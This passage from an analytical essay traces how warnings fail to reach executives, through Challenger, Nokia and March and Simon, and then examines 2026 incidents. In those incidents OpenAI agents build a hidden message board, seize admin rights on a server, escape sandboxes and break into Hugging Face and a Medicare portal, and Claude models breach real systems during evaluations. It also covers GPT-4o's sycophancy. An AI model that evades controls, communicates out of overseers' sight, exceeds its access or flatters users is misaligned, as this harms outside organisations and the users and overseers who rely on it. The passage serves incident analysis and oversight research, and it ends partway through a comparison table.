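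Williamson's formula makes strong assumptions: every layer loses the same fraction, no layer restores what an earlier one lost, and the message has only one route. But in the invented case, the team lead improved the warning by picking out the password search. Companies also have more than one route. If 41% is the chance that a warning gets through at all, a second, independent chain of the same length would raise that chance to 65%. If 41% is instead the share of the warning's content that arrives, that share may or may not include the one sentence that matters. The 0.8 is only illustrative, so the formula shows how quickly small losses add up but cannot predict what a particular chief executive will hear.

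### Conclusions without their doubts

James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) describes how a message tends to lose its supporting evidence first. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion, so the recipient cannot check the reasoning and has to trust the sender. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption. By the third or fourth transfer, a guess that its author held with 60% confidence can look like an established fact, even though nobody has lied.

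According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, experts sometimes leave out their doubts because they feel that stating how uncertain they are would imply more precision than they have. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is.

In April 2025, people at OpenAI voiced a doubt about an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, but the company gave it little weight. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

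OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before the launch. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked it for dangerous uses, and tried it with a small number of ChatGPT users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which they informally called a "vibe check". The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it, although OpenAI researchers were already working on related issues such as emotional reliance. The people deciding whether to launch had good results from the tests and the user trial but only a vague concern from the expert testers, and they approved the launch.

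The good numbers were also not fully independent of the model's training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI's user trials count the same ratings, among other measures. The model therefore passed a test that partly measured what it had been trained to do, which was to please users. A manager who saw only "user trial: positive" could not have noticed this overlap.

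The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its testers on the basis of automated tests and the user trial. A writer at Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was more sympathetic, writing that odd models are common, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that relying on a personal impression feels risky when perhaps hundreds of other signals look fine.

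The episode only partly fits March and Simon's idea. According to OpenAI, the testers' unease reached whoever made the decision. But it came without reasons that anyone could weigh against a score, possibly because the testers had not yet worked them out. OpenAI does not say who made the decision or how senior they were.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user trial looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before release. OpenAI published these commitments a week after the launch, too early to know whether they would work.

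### Reports shaded by interest

So far, everyone in the chain has wanted the same outcome. Suppose instead that a team lead thinks the chief executive overreacts to risks, perhaps because every delay hurts her team. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much someone in her position can credibly report.

Crawford and Sobel analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on the sender's report. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver can't check it, a situation economists call cheap talk. In their model, the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls into. The further apart the two people's preferences are, the fewer ranges there can be.

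Lecture slides from Columbia University give a standard example. The risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The leader wants a response that exactly matches the risk, while the subordinate wants one that is always 0.05 milder. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want, so large misses hurt far more than small ones.

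If the leader took exact figures at face value, the subordinate would shave 0.05 off each of them. The leader would learn to add it back, the subordinate would shave off more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Broad grades such as "low" and "high" can survive, provided that the subordinate never gains by naming the wrong one. The cut-offs between them follow in four steps:

1. A leader who knows only that the risk lies in a certain range responds at its midpoint, which is the average risk in that range.
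2. At a cut-off *c*, the subordinate must be indifferent between the grade below and the grade above, or she would move some cases across the line. She wants a response of *c* − 0.05, so this point has to lie halfway between the two midpoints.
3. If the range below *c* has width *L* and the range above has width *U*, the midpoints are *c* − *L*/2 and *c* + *U*/2. Halfway between them is *c* + (*U* − *L*)/4. Setting this equal to *c* − 0.05 gives *U* = *L* − 0.2, so each range is 0.2 narrower than the one below it.
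4. With three ranges, the widths *L*, *L* − 0.2 and *L* − 0.4 must add up to 1. This gives *L* = 0.533 for the lowest range and cut-offs at 0.533 and 0.867. With four ranges, the top one would need a width of −0.05, which is impossible, so three is the maximum.

| Grade reported | Actual risk | Leader's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

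"Low" covers more than half the scale, so the leader can't tell a trivial fault from a fairly serious one. "High" is much more precise, because a leader has little reason to doubt a bad report from someone who would rather play risks down. For a gap of any size *b*, each range is 4*b* narrower than the one below it. Even two ranges fit only if 4*b* is less than 1, so at a gap of 0.25 or more the leader learns nothing from any report. The maximum number of grades isn't guaranteed either. At a gap of 0.05, there are also stable outcomes in which the subordinate uses only two grades or the leader ignores every report.

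Nobody has measured this gap in an AI company. Real managers deal with each other repeatedly, so a reputation for honesty has some value, and they can also check what they are told. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models, begun by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An executive who asks for the logs as well as the grade moves somewhat closer to the second situation, and can at least ask about any logs the subordinate leaves out.

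### Reluctance and fear

A subordinate may put off reporting bad news even with nothing to gain from a milder response. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to show that bad news was enough to cause it, so they tried to exclude other influences, such as past dealings between the two people and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Participants learned that there was good or bad news for someone called Glen, and were less willing to tell him when it was bad. But Vaswani (2014), a student's summary of the experiment, reports that all but one passed the message on after Glen prompted them.

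Later researchers found the effect again but disagreed about its cause. For *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), researchers put 330 women into pairs and timed how long they took to give each other news. The effect appeared among both friends and strangers, and seemed to reflect concern about how the messenger would come across. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, the reluctance was just as strong whether the recipient got in touch in person, by text message or by email, which fitted better with a private fear of upsetting the recipient. None of these messengers was reporting to a boss or risking a career, and none had caused the bad news. An engineer who reports a forgotten network exception, however, may be reporting a colleague's mistake or their own.

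Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). The employees worked in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising, and were recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, 34 of the 40 (85%) recalled some occasion when they did not feel able to bring up a concern that mattered to them. Roughly half described themselves as comfortable, in general, with speaking up. They had most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5% mentioned. This matters for technical warnings because many of them imply that somebody did a job badly.

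The 85% figure includes anyone who had stayed silent even once in their career, so it does not measure the share of warnings that go missing. The sample was also small and came from one university's classes, and the answers relied on memory.

NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* describes employees who stay silent both because they expect to suffer for speaking up and because they believe it would make no difference. It cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan studied the sense of powerlessness behind this silence in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports their finding that people who felt they had little power tended to hold back, but much less so if they thought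 their supervisor was open to their views.

The Finnish phone maker Nokia shows how reluctance can build up across a company. It sold 49% of the world's smartphones in 2007 and 34% in 2010, while Apple's share rose from 3% to 16%. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers and with outside experts. The study found that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers mostly feared their own superiors and peers. The two fears reinforced each other. Top managers pressed for faster results without explaining how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers, afraid of losing status or their jobs, reported more progress than they had made. Interviewees described faking progress with a demonstration, hiding poor results from usability tests,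 and waiting for someone else to mention a problem first. One executive vice president believed that a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was badly delayed.

Nokia's chief executive had been paying attention. The company knew about the iPhone about a year before its launch and had fairly good specifications. A manager who worked close to the chief executive recalled that he raised touch screens at every executive meeting, put them into everyone's goals and spoke directly with technical middle managers. This was promising by Rickover's standards, but Rickover understood reactors, and Nokia's top management team included no software engineers. The chief executive could follow up on a promise but had trouble judging whether it was realistic. Top managers also tended to favour newcomers who promised more, which taught everyone else to promise more too.

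Vuori and Huy's study was unusually careful for its kind. They asked people at different levels about the same events, checked their answers against internal documents, and presented their conclusions to 23 of the interviewees, 21 of whom agreed. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers and invited criticism. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings, but people who recognised the story may have been more likely to reply. Everyone was also looking back on a famous failure, and the study had no comparison with a company that succeeded even though its people were afraid. Its evidence also concerns late phones, and news of a delay is a different kind of bad news from a warning that a system is unsafe.

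### Warning signs that became normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. The cold that morning had stiffened the rubber. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights too, but each time the shuttle had returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called NASA's response to the damage "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a warning sign because nothing bad has yet followed it.

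NASA ran the shuttle programme in four levels. Contractors were at Level IV, including Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters. Project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center were at Level III, the programme manager was at Level II, and the head of space flight was at Level I. The official inquiry published its findings in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). It concluded that the people who approved the launch did not know three things:

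- the recent history of problems with the O-rings and the joint;
- Thiokol's initial written advice against launching below 53°F (about 12°C);
- the continuing opposition of Thiokol's engineers after their managers had reversed that advice.

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

NASA's senior managers had several chances to learn of the O-ring problem. In July 1985, after a particularly worrying case of damage, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it six times in a row. Managers at Level I and Level II did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. Projects also had to log every anomaly for Level II, but the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the log. Mulloy testified that he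 had told everyone, but the Commission found that the seriousness of the concern had not reached Level I and that the paperwork for *Challenger*'s flight did not mention it.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued by telephone for waiting until the O-rings were warmer. They couldn't prove the seals would fail, because they had little data for such low temperatures. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a private break, during which a senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then approved the launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening was trying to prove it was not. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects, confirmed that he decided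 not to take the dispute to Level II. The Rogers Commission noted with some surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, looked at what people at different levels believed about the danger. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, as Feynman (1986), in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. He also collected estimates for the main engines alone:

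| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Distance from the work cannot fully explain these differences, because the manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's. They knew the engines best, but their company also sold them. Feynman took his figures from interviews and documents rather than a systematic survey, but that matters little when the estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. In a passage reprinted by Laboratorium (2003), he wrote that if the managers sincerely believed their figure, it demonstrated "an almost incredible lack of communication between themselves and their working engineers".

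Feynman also explained why a run of successes is a poor guide to risk. Managers treated earlier flights with damaged O-rings as evidence that the damage was acceptable, which he compared to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last mission. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 79% if the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it were 1 in 100,000. The record therefore did very little to show which estimate was right, but it must have reassured the people who had watched every launch.

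NASA's standards also loosened. Tests had shown that an O-ring would fail only after losing three times as much material as it had lost in flight, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong. He found that standards for the engines were loosening too. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but some at NASA proposed counting only a blade that had broken completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

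Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular view that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. NASA's procedures allowed waivers, and after each flight with O-ring damage, engineers and managers found a technical reason to accept the risk. Each decision looked reasonable next to the one before it. By January 1986, the people at Marshall no longer saw the damage as a warning, so they did not think they were hiding one. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses Vaughan's account alongside other interpretations.

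Much of the Rogers Commission's evidence supports her. The Commission found that Level III managers believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings, and that NASA had carried out the formal review step by step. Other findings are harder to reconcile with her view. The Commission wrote that NASA played down the joint problems in management briefings as they grew more serious, and that managers at Marshall tended to keep potentially serious problems to themselves. NASA's own history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, summarizes the inquiry as concluding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That phrase covers both managers who knew and kept quiet, who would need a reason to speak, and managers who had talked themselves out of the danger and so had nothing to report.

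### What a more attentive executive could change

An attentive executive can do most about control loss and uncertainty absorption, because nobody in the chain is trying to obstruct the executive. Reading three original transcripts, or calling the engineer who found the fault, bypasses all four transfers. Asking who disagreed, and why, can recover doubts that a summary left out. Glen got his message by asking for it. If the shuttle's programme manager had telephoned Thiokol's engineers on the evening of 27 January, he would have heard their objections within minutes.

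Paying closer attention helps an executive less when people shade their reports strategically. Asking more questions helps if the executive can verify the answers, but otherwise the answers will be shaded too. In Crawford and Sobel's example, the number of grades that a leader can trust depends entirely on the gap between what the leader wants and what the person reporting wants. Reducing that gap from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise the maximum from three grades to seven. A company could try to reduce it by judging a team lead on whether her risk reports proved accurate rather than on whether the model shipped on time.

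A leader's openness and attention both affect how afraid managers are, though not always as the leader intends. The research on powerlessness suggests that an open supervisor makes a real difference. But Nokia's chief executive gave touch screens constant attention, and managers who were afraid of their superiors probably felt this as more pressure. They needed to see that a colleague could report a delay and keep their job. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* describes interviews about the company's later recovery, in which researchers found that a new board had got top managers to express opinions they had previously suppressed.

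Normalization is the hardest to counter by attention alone, because an executive who has followed every successful flight has learned the same wrong lesson as everyone else. An outsider may still find the damage strange, as Feynman did, but would also need the authority to stop a launch. At NASA, flights could continue with a signed waiver, but stopping them required proof that the engineers did not have. Executives can put the burden of proof back on whoever wants to proceed, which Lund said was the normal arrangement. They also have to address the commercial pressure that shifted it. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer, and they would have faced that pressure even if people at NASA had read the reports more closely.

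## What leaders knew before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

The Rogers Commission could trace the O-ring warnings level by level because NASA had kept its paperwork and the people involved testified. AI companies left a thinner record of their 2026 incidents, but three cases are documented well enough to trace at least part of a warning's path. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then discovered that its Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking evaluations in another organisation's test environment.

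Neither company intended this. OpenAI's agents were trying to finish tasks that staff had set them, and they got in by exploiting software flaws and using login details that people had accidentally exposed online.

### Eight weeks of signs at OpenAI

Most of what is public about the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI therefore chose which facts to include, though several are unflattering to the company.

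The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on internet files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, failed to reach the internet through the internal package server, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note asking for a file it needed. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. The table shows what people at the company noticed.

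| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report does not say |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network traffic. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
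| 5 July | The package server had failed the night before. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | They opened a security incident, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' login details |
| 7 July | Staff had rebuilt the server and closed the known holes | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its own data |
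| 19–20 July | A new alert led to files containing Hugging Face login details, which matched Hugging Face's own investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face, stopped the evaluations and began containment. It went public on 21 July |

On 27 June, on-call responders worked out that agents were using the server both to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. Yet according to the report, the leaders of incident response, who missed the significance of the messages in early July, did not know the message board existed. Either nobody passed this information up to them or a summary left it out. The report does not include the communications that would show which.

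It also doesn't explain why the evaluation could continue. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before the alert was traced to a hacking evaluation, and they kept using those rights until the server failed on 4 July. Tracing the alert may have seemed to settle the matter.

The sighting in late May, about 46 days before the break-in, may have mattered more. Models in training still had access to the message board and the unintended internet connection, and one of them was the research model that later did most of the damage. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to talk to each other, which probably made them more likely to think of a message board in July. If somebody had stopped the training in May, OpenAI might have prevented both the breach and the agents' habit of improvising ways to communicate.

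By 5 July, the responders had strong evidence that something serious had happened. They worked quickly, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw they had found to the server's developer. They repaired the server but did not address the agents' behaviour. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again, and later that day agents started a new message board. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

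OpenAI staff had seen agents get around their controls in May and again in June, so before the restart they could have asked whether the same agents would look for another way out. The agents escaped the second time through a separate flaw that nobody had known about, and engineers could not have fixed it in advance. But that is a weak explanation for the restart, because staff didn't need to know about the flaw to ask the question.

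The report does not identify who advised against stopping the run or who approved the restart, or give the date when Altman or the board first heard of the problem. Teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the company had identified the scope of the activity, apparently from around 20 July. The evidence shows a failure by the responders and the managers above them, but does not show one by anyone more senior.

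OpenAI writes that its current monitoring system, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running at the time. This is plausible, since the models were often explicit in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue. An earlier alarm helps only if staff act on it, and OpenAI is now writing an escalation protocol for that purpose.

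It might also have helped to ask whether the agents could complete the tasks. The hacking evaluation had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The people who created the evaluation had said that some tasks might be impossible, although OpenAI does not say when it learned this. An executive doesn't need hacking expertise to ask what a very persistent agent will do with a task it can't finish. Grove's managers asked this kind of specific question when people wanted expensive equipment.

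OpenAI acted within days of linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July. It stopped training the model itself on 25 July and found one more copy running on 29 July. In September, another model got through the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review also found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. The company, which by then was familiar with this behaviour, paused training of its most advanced models.

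### What employees had told executives

OpenAI's report describes signs in logs and alerts, and journalists have since reported that people also warned executives directly. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman in The New York Times, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the full article, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, employees had raised similar concerns for months and had also asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software that the company used to manage day-to-day safety.

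In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cited five people who said staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, beginning before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

The two articles rest on different kinds of evidence, and OpenAI answered some of their claims more directly than others.

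| Reported claim | Who or what supports it | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Executives answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule | Messages that the Times saw, and two unnamed employees | It takes all reports seriously and has internal channels for safety issues |
| OpenAI added no security measures in response | The same unnamed employees | It keeps updating its security practices but recognises "a need to move faster" |
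| Altman was not closely involved in security | Unnamed employees | None in the article |
| Staff warned senior leaders and the board for years | Five unnamed people | It invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states |
| OpenAI did not regularly review the security of internal tools, including sandboxes | Three unnamed people | It now reviews them regularly |

The emails are the best evidence so far for the priorities explanation. Jan Leike complained of general neglect, whereas these employees said a particular control was too weak, and the executives replied about the schedule. Reporters saw the messages, so the account of the exchange does not depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI has also confirmed part of what the employees said. It acknowledges in its technical report that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on the coding agents its own staff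 use, rather than on research work such as training and evaluation. The employees were apparently right about the gap, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring that covered it would have given more than a day's notice.

The article does not name the executives who replied or reproduce the emails, so outsiders cannot tell how specific the warning was or whether anyone offered to look into it later. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in the article, which is another reason for caution. The release schedule does not explain everything, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part, but in a version with reduced safeguards. Pressure to release may have set the pace of all testing, but nobody has shown that it determined how staff tested the prototype.

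Altman's reported distance from security only partly fits the inspection explanation. According to the unnamed employees, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, handled many of the daily decisions. If so, one of the company's most senior executives was directly involved in security decisions, and the break-in still happened. A chief executive may reasonably delegate security to a colleague of that rank. Whether Altman delegated the work or abandoned it depends on what he asked Brockman and Stuckey and how often, which the article does not report.

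In the older warnings that Reuters reported, staff mainly feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get at OpenAI's technology. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about Chinese espionage and shared it with some board members after a hacker had taken details of the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker saw only chat channels that were open to the whole company. The claim most relevant to 2026 is that employees often modified the sandboxes for their own work, and that the changes were not always tested for security problems. The three sources worried about intruders, but the same weakness could also help an agent escape.

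The Aschenbrenner memo also complicates the reporting-line explanation, because some directors heard from an employee. But the memo gave them much less than regular independent reports would have. They had nobody to check it for them, and the board's membership changed after Altman's dismissal and return that November.

Some of OpenAI's critics have spoken under their own names. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had broken into its systems. They said the company initially objected to their approach, and Stuckey wrote in a shared chat that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security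 nonprofit, reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through the official channel. By his account, the report sat unaddressed until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. His experience supports the idea that direct contact works better than formal channels for raising warnings, although it is a single case and Wardle already knew people at the company.

One person told Reuters that in August, after the break-in, a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security. The company evidently had people who could do the work, and its leaders could have moved some of them sooner.

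### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face record does not cover senior executives. For the Medicare breach, part of the correspondence is also public. In November 2026, an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

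Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, staff began searching through billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August the security team had recorded the breach internally. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, and had then known about it for at least 29 without telling the agency. During those 29 days, it published its long report on Hugging Face.

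OpenAI's email about the security flaw reached Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, 10 September. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and its security staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. On Monday, the agency's head of information security gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" while his team tested whether the flaw was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. The email had offered a briefing, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the *Guardian*, the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

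The government was therefore responsible for its nine-day delay and OpenAI for its 83-day delay, but in both cases technical staff wanted to establish the facts before telling anyone senior or outside the organisation. OpenAI has said it meant to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation. Services Australia checked that the flaw was real before the news spread widely. Verifying first makes sense for an ordinary software fault, because most tip-offs are probably minor. But here an American company was reporting that its AI had broken into a government system, which warranted a phone call before anyone had tested the flaw.

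OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave much the same explanation to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. His account implies that staff misunderstood the warning. It also suits the company, because a misjudgment sounds better than a decision to keep quiet. Later events give his account some support, as Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify people even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

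It is less clear how widely the breach was known inside OpenAI. Bot Mutiny, again citing the *Guardian*, reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. Either Altman knew and passed up a chance to tell the government in person, or his staff had kept a break-in at a foreign government agency from him for weeks. A committee could have asked him which of these failures had occurred, but he declined to appear on 6 October and sent Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attended a separate Senate hearing on 1 October. CNA's *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* reports that OpenAI cited the short notice, and that a person familiar with the matter gave the same reason for Anthropic.

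Australia has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the 29 days but not the 54 days before them, when the company had nothing to report because nobody had looked.

### Tests in someone else's environment

Anthropic had not looked either until OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to review its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that the review had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The tests dated back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so some of the activity had probably gone unnoticed for about three months.

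According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running with their hacking safeguards switched off in an environment that belonged to another organisation, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access. In one case, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website. The models may still have believed that everything they saw was part of a simulation, though Anthropic also describes them as reckless.

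Anthropic's leaders had been paying attention to technical risks that spring and had slowed the company down to deal with them. In February staff undid three days of training after they saw signs that a model was cheating on its tasks. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. It also paused most new product features and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company that always chose speed would not have done this, so the priorities explanation is harder to apply to Anthropic than to OpenAI.

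However, Anthropic says of this effort, "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. This sampling resembles Grove's advice to check at random, and it didn't find the break-ins. Random checks are good at measuring how common a fault is, but they can easily miss a rare one, even when a single case is enough to do harm.

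Anthropic is less convincing about who was responsible. It calls the incidents "a failure of operational security", yet says its internal security was not a contributing factor because they happened in someone else's environment. Both statements may be true, but Anthropic had supplied models without their usual safeguards and relied largely on a single layer of protection that it did not control. A developer remains responsible for a test it delegates, whether to an outside evaluator or to an employee. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice, since it now asks its outside evaluators to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, to confirm that the tasks are solvable, and to monitor runs as they happen.

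Anthropic's automated systems sometimes correctly flagged a flawed training environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to settle each flagged case. The dismissals seem more like mistakes by strained reviewers than executives ignoring warnings.

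Before July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both watched the agents that their own staff used for coding and gave evaluations less attention. The companies compete fiercely and have different leaders, so a shared assumption probably explains this better than the failings of any one executive. People may have thought of an evaluation as a contained measurement, when in fact it gave a highly capable agent a difficult goal with its safeguards switched off. This gives some support to the novelty explanation, but only for the period before anyone saw a warning sign, which at OpenAI ended in late May.

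The Times reports in a single sentence that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their most advanced AI escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. That sentence groups these incidents with Anthropic's but doesn't identify who first noticed them or what that person did. The article also counts a dozen or so incidents at OpenAI, more than at any other company. Daniel Kokotajlo told the paper that OpenAI's security seemed very bad, but that the other companies were not much better. These counts depend partly on how hard each company has looked, so a company that has searched less may know of fewer incidents. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases.

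### Matching the cases to the five failures

The table divides the longer cases into stages because a warning could fail one way in May and another way in July. "Strong" evidence means an organisation has admitted the main facts or documents record them. "Moderate" means part of the story has such support and the rest depends on people who are unnamed or have a stake in the matter. None of the accounts shows anyone bypassing an approval step. The restart on 7 July might be an example if OpenAI's rules required a sign-off that nobody sought, but OpenAI does not say in its report who had to approve the restart.

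| Case and stage | Type of failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: sighting in late May | Possibly a warning that nobody passed up | Moderate. OpenAI admits the sighting but does not say what the team did about it |
| Hugging Face: from the June alert to the July restart | A warning that nobody passed up, or that leaders did not understand | Strong that the leaders of incident response missed its significance, weak on which failure was to blame |
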